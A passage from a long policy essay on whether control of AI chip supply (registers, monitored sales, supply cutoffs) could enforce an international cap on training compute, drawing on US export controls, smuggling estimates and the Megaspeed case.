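Premise 4 is that control of the chip suppliers allows the parties to a cap to detect and punish cheating. Suppose China, the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea all accept a cap and are willing to order their chip companies to support it. They could require suppliers to report every AI chip they produce, sell only to customers who accept monitoring, and stop supplying any state that breaks the cap. Treaty designers have paid more attention to counting chips than to withholding them. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six would track chip production and three include export controls on AI chips, though several of the eight deal only with verification.

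### Counting chips as they are made

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which states would give every state-of-the-art AI chip a unique ID and record who holds it from manufacture to destruction. Belfield thinks the register could start with reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta). That list now looks too short, because it omits Oracle, one of the five largest owners of AI chips, and Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, which a cap that includes China would have to cover.

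Inspectors can use the register to check whether any chips are missing. Suppose chipmakers report making 1,000,000 new AI chips. Owners have 985,000 in declared data centers and 10,000 in transit, and inspectors have watched 3,000 being destroyed. That leaves 2,000 missing. Belfield proposes holding the last recorded owner of each missing chip responsible, which would give every seller a reason to check its customers.

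He expects random audits to be enough, since a frontier training run needs so many chips. Whether he is right depends on the cap. Suppose a company has registered 100,000 chips and secretly moved 2,000 of them. Inspectors who check for 200 randomly chosen chips have a 98 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If the company moved only 290, about as many as a 100-day training run of 10^24 FLOP needs, that chance falls to 44 percent.

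Scher and colleagues would have owners update their registers at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, and a factory that inspectors couldn't track would have to stop making AI chips. The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles is one precedent. It let inspectors watch the gates of designated former missile factories for 13 years, and weigh or sometimes X-ray any vehicle big enough to carry a missile. Chips are harder to monitor because a thief can carry one out in a bag, and inspectors can't tell much about what it can do by looking at it. They would therefore have to follow each chip through every stage of production.

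Tracking chips looks easier than searching for secret data centers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer it partly because developers may learn to spread one training run over many small sites, while nearly all the chips come from a few factories. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if tracking failed, the parties could halt production of AI chips. They doubt that anyone could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, because it would have to be so large and complex. Thieves could still take chips in transit, and the fewer chips a violation requires, the more such thefts matter.

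### Selling only to monitored customers

Belfield's agreement borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The NPT's members may export nuclear material and processing equipment only to states that accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to guard against diversion to weapons. Belfield imagines a similar agency for AI. Only states it certified as properly supervising their AI developers could import large numbers of state-of-the-art chips.

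He thinks supplier states would cooperate because a "compute haven", a state that attracts AI developers by leaving them unsupervised, could undercut their own rules. The licensing work should also be manageable, because state-of-the-art AI chips were fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, according to a 2024 estimate he quotes.

Scher and colleagues propose similar rules for sales, presuming approval for sales of AI chips between members of their treaty and denial for sales to anyone else. Sales of chipmaking equipment, even between members, would need the consent of both the United States and China. States outside the treaty could still rent monitored chips in member states unless the members decided otherwise. Outsiders would therefore lose control of hardware but not necessarily the use of AI, so staying out would hurt them less and might cause less resentment.

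Conditional sales would be most useful for a low cap, because nearly every government would have to enforce it at home. Few of those governments can make AI chips, and many want them. The United States and China could make supervision a condition of importing chips, without having to persuade each government that frontier training is dangerous.

A seller has less leverage after delivering the chips. Belfield would therefore like chips that slow down or stop unless a digital certificate is regularly renewed. He would also have servers measure how long a chip takes to answer a signal, because a chip moved from Europe to China would take measurably longer to answer a server in Europe. These features would make a sale more like a lease, but they aren't ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop versions that could withstand covert tampering by a capable state,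 and hope that engineers could fit them to existing chips in another one or two years.

### Cutting off a violator

Supply denial means refusing to supply a particular state or firm with chips or what it needs to make them. It could provide the targeted punishment missing from the three-state example, because the two victims could punish the cheat while keeping the cap between themselves.

While chips are scarce, suppliers lose little by refusing a customer. But somebody has to decide that the evidence of a violation is good enough and order the refusal. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out this step and end their analysis at detection. Scher and colleagues start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and would allow states to escalate to disrupting a forbidden project by other means. They evidently don't expect a refusal to sell chips to stop every violator.

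### When the threat is large enough

A simple condition shows what the threat depends on. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Let G be what a state gains by breaking the cap and V the value to it of the chips it will need in future. Let s be the share of those chips that it can make itself and p the chance that the others detect the violation. A cutoff costs the state (1 − s)V, so its expected loss from cheating is p(1 − s)V. It complies if

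G ≤ p(1 − s)V.

If G = 3, p = 0.5 and V = 10, a state that makes a fifth of its own chips (s = 0.2) expects to lose 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4 by cheating, more than the 3 it would gain. The expected loss equals the gain at s = 0.4, and a state that makes a larger share of its own chips does better by cheating.

Better detection raises the share at which deterrence fails, but only up to a point:

| Chance of detection (p) | Highest s at which the state still complies |
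|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 |

The condition assumes that a cutoff always follows detection. If suppliers would act on only 70 percent of detected violations, a p of 0.5 falls to 0.35, and deterrence fails once the state can make 14 percent of its own chips. If G is greater than V, no amount of inspection will deter the state. A government may well judge that G exceeds V if it expects a forbidden model to give it a decisive and lasting lead.

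V includes only what a state would otherwise have received, so a supplier that already refuses to sell it good chips has little left to withhold. This is a serious problem for using American export controls to enforce a cap on China. In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under license, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them as they tried to build up their own supply (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). To deter China by withholding chips, the United States would first have to offer it chips worth having. Belfield makes a related point in defense of his agreement, which would give China a route to chips that the controls deny it.

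Every chip sold to raise V also adds to the computing power the buyer could use to violate the cap, unless the seller can monitor the chip or switch it off. Conditional sales therefore have to be in place before supply denial can work well.

### The chips that are already installed

Denying a state new chips doesn't remove the ones it already has. It could go on using those for years, while a forbidden training run might take 100 days. Chinese companies already have access to enough computing power, at least in principle, to exceed even a cap of 5 × 10^26 FLOP many times over.

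Belfield answers that state-of-the-art chips are hard to stockpile because new generations soon make them obsolete. This is a good answer if the worry is a race. If world computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, a state that holds a tenth of it and gets no new chips will have about 3 percent after one year and 1 percent after two. But a cap is a fixed number of FLOP, and an old chip performs as many operations as it did when new, so a state that has fallen far behind its rivals can still break the cap.

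A successful cap would also make old chips lose their relative value more slowly. Scher and colleagues would let the United States and China limit annual chip production to replacements and modest growth. If total capacity then stayed constant and chips lasted five years, a state with a tenth of the world's capacity would still have 8 percent of it a year after a cutoff and 6 percent after two years. A cutoff does less harm when others are buying chips slowly, as they might be under a cap.

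It would be better to monitor the chips already installed as well as new ones. Scher and colleagues argue that monitoring only new chips is not enough, even if they soon outnumber the old ones, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. They would give each member 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, register it and place it in a declared facility. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Inspectors could then watch what the chips do and, if necessary, have the power cut.

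Finding the chips is the hard part. Koopmanschap and Barten think open sources can reveal most data centers of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody has tried to hide them. Smaller sites are harder to spot, since the cooling equipment for 1,000 looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and a facility of 100 fits in a shipping container. If a state hides its data centers, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, the largest of which could reach 10^26 FLOP in about a month.

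Control of new supply indirectly helps limit hidden stocks of chips. Investigators can subtract the chips they have found from the total in production records. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that this would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which is the most a secret cluster could contain. They also point out that if all new chips enter monitored facilities, inspectors have to find hidden stock only once, at the start. After that it can't grow, and its owner would have trouble replacing chips that failed.

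Scher and colleagues considered the more drastic option of dismantling existing AI chips and the supply chain that makes them. A state that wanted to break the cap might then need a decade or more to rebuild, and a refusal to supply it would be a powerful threat. They chose to keep the chips because people benefit from using existing AI models. That is a reasonable choice, but it makes their treaty rely much more on inspectors than on control of supply.

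### Why the chokepoints bind China more than the United States

For deterrence, the main difference between the United States and China is how willing other countries would be to cut them off from chip supplies. Washington would readily cut off China, but the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea would be reluctant to cut off the United States.

The supplier states currently organize their cooperation around American policy. Tseng (2026), in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, reports that the United States and nine partners, including Japan and South Korea, signed a declaration on November 15, 2026, promising to help enforce one another's rules on sensitive technology, including AI components. Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands signed it. Belfield, too, expects supplier states to take part because they worry about Chinese capabilities and want good relations with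 Washington. He thinks his proposed AI agency would probably have to begin without China. Those motives would help enforce a cap against China but not against the United States.

One remedy is to give each government some control over the other's chips. Scher and colleagues propose an executive council that includes the United States and China and acts only by consensus. They would also require on-site inspectors from both countries to approve in writing any run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts. Belfield describes a technical version in which a large run can't start until every party has approved it cryptographically.

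If the council has to agree before it can switch off a member's chips, the accused member can block the decision. If chips instead stop working unless both governments keep renewing their certificates, either government can stop them by not renewing. This would bind Washington as firmly as Beijing, but it would also let each government shut down computers that the other's economy depended on, so it seems acceptable only for large training clusters, if at all. A government could still expel the inspectors and remove the locks. Joint custody would make such a violation obvious, but the other side would need some further way to punish it.

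China has its own chokepoint in rare earths and several other critical minerals. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026), the US-China trade truce had been helped by a tacit understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting critical minerals. China had also suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and could restore it by letting the suspension lapse on November 27, 2026.

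China's leverage over minerals contributed to the American retreat over chip design software in 2025, but it didn't prevent the United States from issuing its new rule on chips and remote access on November 16, 2026. Withholding minerals is also a clumsy response to a forbidden training run, because it hurts many industries unrelated to AI. The United States is looking for other sources of minerals, just as China is looking for other chips. The day after the rule came out, President Donald Trump was in Manila promoting deals with India, Australia and Japan to reduce reliance on any one foreign supplier of minerals (The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*). The two governments might keep a shared cap for a while because each could cut the other off, but both are working to end their dependence.

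A war or blockade around Taiwan would stop most new chip supply for everyone. A supplier that can't deliver chips to anyone can't enforce a cap by threatening to withhold them. The United States would still have most of the world's installed chips, but American developers would lose their main source of new ones.

Fear of a crisis could weaken the threat well before a crisis happened. Suppose a state thinks there is a 40 percent chance that it will lose its foreign chips whatever it does. In the earlier example, V would fall from 10 to 6, and with p at 0.5, the threat would then deter only a state that makes no chips.

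Taiwan's legal position is awkward too, since China claims the island and most governments don't recognize it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest following nuclear practice. Taiwan isn't a party to the NPT, but it declares itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. Chinese leaders might accept something similar for chip factories, though that would mean relying on Taiwanese companies to help enforce a treaty against China.

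### Lessons from nuclear exports and the ozone layer

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is the closest precedent for an agreement among sellers. It was formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Its 48 member governments follow common rules for exporting nuclear material and equipment. Since 1992 they have generally required buyers that are not recognized nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities.

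Belfield notes that each dual-use item on the group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. Chips should therefore be easier to control, and they probably are in one respect, because ordinary workshops couldn't supply an EUV machine. Such workshops did make centrifuge parts for the network built by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan, which sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. One of the workshops was in Malaysia, which didn't belong to the group.

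Having few manufacturers doesn't help when the governments decide to make an exception. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its safeguards rule, although India had never joined the NPT and had tested nuclear weapons again in 1998. The United States pushed for the exemption because it wanted closer relations with India, and the other members gave way. A government with influence over chip suppliers could obtain similar exceptions for its friends.

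The nuclear system is also openly unequal. The NPT recognizes five nuclear-armed states, and export controls exist mainly to keep others from joining them. Belfield concedes that critics could call his chip agreement unfair for the same reason. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a precedent for using chip supply to enforce a cap on other states, but it offers hardly any support for enforcing one on a state that controls the supply.

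The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It barred members from importing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, from states outside the treaty, and later from exporting CFCs to them. Once most large economies had joined, a state that stayed out would have lost its customers and suppliers unless it showed that it was meeting the limits anyway. Every UN member state eventually joined.

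Besides its trade rules, the Montreal Protocol induced developing countries to join by giving them more time to comply and money from a common fund. Industry also found affordable substitutes for CFCs, whereas a government that wants the most capable models has no comparable substitute for frontier training. A shared cap could still copy the other inducements, with chips supplied only to countries that accept monitoring.

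The protocol's record with large violators is less encouraging. Russia was still making CFCs in the late 1990s, after its deadline to stop. The other members restricted its CFC exports, but they also paid to close its factories, and production ended in 2000. The case suggests that trade restrictions are better at bringing states into a treaty than at punishing a powerful member.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

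Chip controls have been an issue in US–China talks on AI from the beginning. At the first talks, held in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese side complained about export controls, and the meeting produced no concrete agreement (Bloomberg's *Seven Hours in Geneva Hotel Highlight US-China Struggle on AI* (2024)).

The next serious attempt was the September 2026 summit in Washington between Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping. They agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they left unclear what kinds of incident would count.

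Neither government has been keen to slow down when the other suggested it. Shortly before the summit, China's foreign ministry dismissed American warnings about rapid AI development, which the research firm Omdia thought Beijing saw as an attempt to secure an American advantage (BriefTea's *China rejects US calls to slow down its AI development*). *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026) reports that after the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, called for joint "guardrails and brakes". Trump had already said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and that he didn't want to open American AI to China while leading by at least a year (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). A government that expects to keep such a lead has a reason to hold out, the same one Dulles saw in 1955.

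Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026)). The chip rule followed on November 16, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Xi still told Trump that the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

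Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA reports that none of the written statements from the talks mentioned this agreement. Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). Trump still rejected what he called globalist regulation of the technology. His remark that "whoever wins SI wins" (SI is "super intelligence") implies a very large G (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)).

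None of the announced terms limits training compute, requires a count of chips or allows inspectors into a data center. The incident channel might still lead to something useful. Technology analyst Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents. A cap would also need domestic reporting, because without it neither government could promise much about its developers. But Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

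The two sides did not negotiate an exchange of chips for restraint on AI. Bessent said competition between the countries wouldn't affect the military understanding, and Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips, or perhaps none. He also thought selling none had a drawback, because China would then make its own. In the deterrence condition, refusing to sell reduces V immediately and, if he is right, raises s later.

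## What chip export controls have shown since 2022

The closest thing to a real test of premise 4 is the American effort since October 2022 to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Several governments that host the supply chain have helped, but the United States has had no inspectors in China and no promise from Beijing to comply.

### How the rules changed

Earlier American controls covered chipmaking equipment or specific companies, such as Huawei, which the United States blacklisted in 2019. Chinese companies that weren't blacklisted could still buy the best AI chips. The October 2022 rule closed that gap by controlling chips based on their performance, along with computers that contain them, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) recounts.

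That rule covered only chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia therefore slowed the connections on its A100 and H100 and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek trained the model underlying DeepSeek-R1 on about 2,000 H800s. A year after the original rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection-speed test, which brought both chips under control.

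Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20, which had about 15 percent of the H100's processing speed but faster memory. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported nearly $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before the US Commerce Department began requiring export licenses for the chip in April 2025. Commerce lifted the restriction in July, but the Chinese government then restricted H20 imports.

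These rules restricted exports of Nvidia's fastest chips, but Chinese designers could still buy foreign HBM for their own chips. The December 2024 rule closed that gap. It also gave exporters eight new "red flags", or signs of a suspicious transaction, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. A month later, after TSMC-made processors were discovered in Huawei's chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a compliance rule for chip manufacturers and packagers, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

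Chips could also reach China through third countries, where the US government couldn't watch every buyer. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, tried to reduce the number of spare chips in circulation. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, explains the rule's three tiers. Eighteen close partners could import chips freely, China and other countries under US arms embargoes could import none, and every other country had a basic allowance of 49,901 H100-equivalents through 2027.

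One aim was to keep this middle tier at least a generation behind the frontier, which the rule put at 10^26 FLOP. The allowance was too large to achieve this, because a country that used all of it on one 100-day run, at the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier, would reach 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the diffusion rule and would replace it. The rule would have affected Malaysia most. CSIS cites projections that Malaysian data center capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 by 2027, and that ByteDance alone would lease 628 megawatts.

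The replacement took 18 months, and meanwhile Commerce loosened the controls. In January 2026 it stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, and began to review applications case by case. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) limits a product's shipments to China to half of its shipments to American customers. It also requires an independent American laboratory to test the chips and Chinese buyers to screen anyone who uses them remotely. Nvidia wanted the sales, and Trump had announced in December 2025 that the government would take 25 percent of the proceeds. The change wasn't a response to any gap in the controls. Shipments had halted by late November 2026, according to Global Times (2026).

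### The rule on rented chips

By then the largest legal gap was remote access. A Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could rent the same chip in another country. Commerce had earlier advised that its rules didn't cover the sale of computing capacity, because the seller ships nothing to the customer, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes.

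Washington may have left this gap open on purpose. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that rentals let the US government see what Chinese companies were doing, preserved American market share and kept some leverage for later use. Rentals also let companies take trained models out of a country without moving any chips. Fortune (2025) relayed a report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives of training data, planning to build models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. The Malaysian government was checking the report.

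The rule of November 16, 2026 requires a license to supply chips to any data center in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing power. Several of its details would be useful in a treaty:

- Data centers that share work count as one site.
- The rule also covers customers that train models on behalf of Chinese companies. If a data center won't say who its customers are, its supplier counts as knowing about a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).
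- Chips already installed abroad can need a new authorization if their use changes, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out.

Data centers that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a license. To address smuggling, the rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, and that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions.

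Chinese companies can still rent chips inside the United States, because selling chips to an American company there isn't an export. WilmerHale also questions whether Commerce has the legal authority to regulate remote access, since its earlier request for Congress to pass a law on the subject suggests that it didn't think it already did.

### How many chips got through

Epoch AI estimates, with 90 percent confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the computing power in China.

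One method counts chips that leave legal trade. Epoch AI added up allegations from indictments and journalism, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this number to allow for false claims and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, assuming that 10 to 80 percent is detected. The median estimate was 530,000. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the 282,000. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that denies wrongdoing, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that it smuggled nothing.

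The other method multiplies the number of gray-market sellers inside China by what each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Over both years, this method gave a median of 700,000 and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

ChinaTalk's lower estimate of 452,000 falls within Epoch AI's range, but this is weak confirmation because both drew on an earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. ChinaTalk started from that estimate, and Epoch AI modeled its gray-market method on the same work.

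Trade records offer more independent evidence. Epoch AI found that in 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap would equal roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents at the Supermicro case's ratio of dollars to computing power. Some of the gap may not be smuggling, because the two countries might classify or value some goods differently. Any smuggled chips it reflects are part of the 660,000.

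The processors that TSMC unknowingly made for Huawei are additional to the smuggled chips, because Epoch AI counts Huawei's chips as domestic production. Published estimates run as high as 3 million processor dies, enough for chips equal to about 1 million H100s if Huawei had enough memory and packaging. Huawei can't have put all of them to work by the end of 2025 if Epoch AI is right that China's legal imports and domestic production together came to only about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Even so, these ordinary commercial orders may have brought China as much computing power as smuggling did.

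Rented chips are the hardest to count. Cloud companies don't publish how much computing power China rents from them, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an essay from May 2026. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) reports that, before the November rule, the Institute for Progress expected remote access to supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026. The institute expected that share to reach nearly a third by the end of 2027, compared with 7 percent from smuggling, according to The Business Times. If those forecasts were about right, the controls left open a legal route that was on course to supply several times as much computing power as smuggling.

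### What this leakage would mean for a cap

Smuggled chips amount to only about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, but these 660,000 H100-equivalents working together could perform about 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. The table shows how many complete runs at each cap they could carry out in that time.

| Cap | With 290,000 H100-equivalents | With 660,000 | With 1.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
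| 10^24 FLOP | About 1,000 | About 2,300 | About 5,500 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10 | 22 | 55 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 4 | 11 |

These chips went to many buyers, and nobody has pooled them. A large training run needs its chips in a few well-connected places. To exceed the highest cap in the table, a violator would have to gather 145,000 H100-equivalents, more than a fifth of the median estimate. Somebody would probably notice an effort of that size.

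This reassurance does not hold at 10^24 FLOP. A run of that size takes about 290 H100s, and one gray-market seller told the *New York Times* in 2024 that companies ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time, so a single ordinary purchase could be enough. To prevent such runs, enforcement would have to stop almost every shipment, even small ones.

The high price of smuggled chips doesn't protect a cap very well either. They can cost 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charges. If an H100 costs about $25,000, as CSIS's figures imply, a state paying double could buy enough chips for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP for about $1.5 billion. Paying that much is a serious handicap for a company competing with American developers, but not for a government that badly wants one forbidden model.

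### Whether the controls slowed China

The markup is good evidence that the controls had some effect, since buyers wouldn't pay it if they could get enough chips legally. Large clusters also seem scarce in China. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that Epoch AI ranks as the world's largest AI data center. Investors also expected the November rule to hurt Chinese developers. Shares of MiniMax and Z.AI fell by more than 6 percent the next day.

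The controls can't account for the whole gap in computing power, though it is hard to know how many chips China would have bought without them. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they would probably have bought fewer chips than their American competitors anyway. Beijing's restrictions on the H20 also reduced imports.

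The controls have done less to hold back Chinese AI capability. Chinese models were only months behind American ones, according to the estimates described earlier. Stockpiled chips helped Chinese companies at first. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that High-Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the first rule. More recently, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a social media post that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow into China. Even if his claim is true, the companies may have rented the chips legally.

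The effect of the controls may grow, because computing power that a company can't get this year affects the models it releases next year. The performance of current models therefore partly reflects earlier, looser rules. CNBC reported in late November that tighter access to Nvidia chips, together with limits on distillation, could widen the gap between American and Chinese models through 2027. A Chinese analyst quoted by Global Times also thought the gap could last for quite some time.

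More important for a cap, the controls did not prevent training runs well above 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much. American officials never set out to stop runs of that size, so the controls didn't fail by the officials' standard, but enforcing a low cap would require much stricter controls.

### Megaspeed and the will to enforce

Megaspeed began as a spinoff of a Chinese gaming company and became Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, according to press reports cited by C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could list only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 would be equivalent to roughly 111,000 H100s. They could be in storage or at a site Nvidia didn't see. Megaspeed says it complies with American export controls.

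The US government had noticed a problem early on. Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026) summarizes the timeline that the Commerce and Justice Departments published:

- In 2024, Commerce opened an investigation after spotting suspicious activity.
- In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected a site.

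Commerce didn't add Megaspeed to its trade blacklist until November 23, 2026, 17 months after that inspection, which was enough time for five 100-day training runs. Nvidia's decision to stop selling will have limited the damage, but Nvidia couldn't take back chips already delivered, and blacklisting Megaspeed couldn't recover them either.

Bessent said that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had backed the listing "for months", but that the decision belonged to Commerce. Commerce acted only after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned earlier in November, having admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. China calls the accusation groundless. *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* (Eastland and Diaz, 2026) reports that Nvidia's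 board reinstated him on the day of the listing, after Trump intervened. Democratic lawmakers are investigating whether Nvidia influenced Commerce's handling of the case.

Commerce delayed action against other companies too. It had added no company to the blacklist since October 2025, and it held off on listing more than 100 that officials had flagged as security risks, including DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT, to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing (The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026)). China could retaliate by withholding minerals, so each new listing carried a risk for the United States. This resembles the three-state example, in which the victims of a violation preferred to overlook it.

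Nvidia and the US government both stood to gain financially from chip sales to China. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, has repeatedly argued that selling more chips there would benefit the United States, and the government planned to take a share of the revenue from H200 sales. Countries that host data centers also benefit from them. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), but the announcement followed years of rapid data center growth.

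The deterrence condition assumed that a cutoff always follows detection. Megaspeed came under suspicion quickly but was officially penalized late. As late as November 29, 2026, White House adviser Kevin Hassett was saying that Washington would tighten its controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. The record since 2022 would do little to deter a potential violator who considered how often, and how soon, suspicion leads to a penalty.

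### What carries over to a shared cap

The Chinese government opposes the export controls, but it would have formally agreed to a shared cap. Selling smuggled chips isn't illegal in China today. Under a cap it presumably would be, and Chinese police could raid gray-market sellers whom American agents can't reach. If Beijing kept its word, far fewer chips should escape control than the estimates above suggest. But if Beijing itself broke the agreement, those estimates might be too low, because a state can hide purchases better than a reseller who has to advertise for customers.

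Monitored sales should also reduce demand for smuggled chips. During the H20 ban of April to July 2025, smugglers reportedly brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China, and ending the ban seemed at first to reduce gray-market demand. This evidence is thin because China itself soon blocked the H20. Monitored chips might also satisfy only developers who want to serve customers, and those planning a forbidden training run would still look for unmonitored ones.

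Export controls and a cap also have different standards of success. Export controls can succeed by keeping China behind, even if some chips leak through. The H200 rule follows this logic by tying sales in China to sales in the United States, so the permitted number rises as American companies buy more. A cap has to limit the total number of unmonitored chips, which a ratio doesn't do.

Some practical lessons should still apply. Comparing import records with chips on site exposed a large discrepancy at Megaspeed, which supports the case for a chip register. The slow response suggests that treaty designers should decide in advance what happens when an owner can't account for its chips. A bill by Senator Pete Ricketts would have restricted sales to Megaspeed immediately and given Commerce 30 days to decide whether to list the company. A treaty could similarly suspend deliveries as soon as a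 large discrepancy appeared and resume them once the owner had explained it.

The controls are much weaker evidence of whether the United States would obey a cap itself. They have never limited how many chips an American developer may use at home, and the November rule exempts American companies even in the five countries it identifies as having a high risk of diversion. Under a cap, Washington would have to restrain Nvidia's largest American customers, and it took years to act firmly against one foreign customer.

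## How soon rival chip supply could emerge

Premise 5 is that the bottlenecks last long enough to matter. For hardware, this depends mainly on China, which is trying to replace foreign suppliers at every step of the chip supply chain. A state that wants to break a compute cap needs only enough chips for one forbidden training run. China can make those much sooner than its companies can match Nvidia, TSMC or ASML, which is what forecasters usually try to predict.

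### Chip design

Huawei's main AI chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, has about half the peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's lead in peak speed is about 7-fold in 2026 and expects it to reach 17.5-fold in 2027, even if Huawei keeps to its published roadmap.

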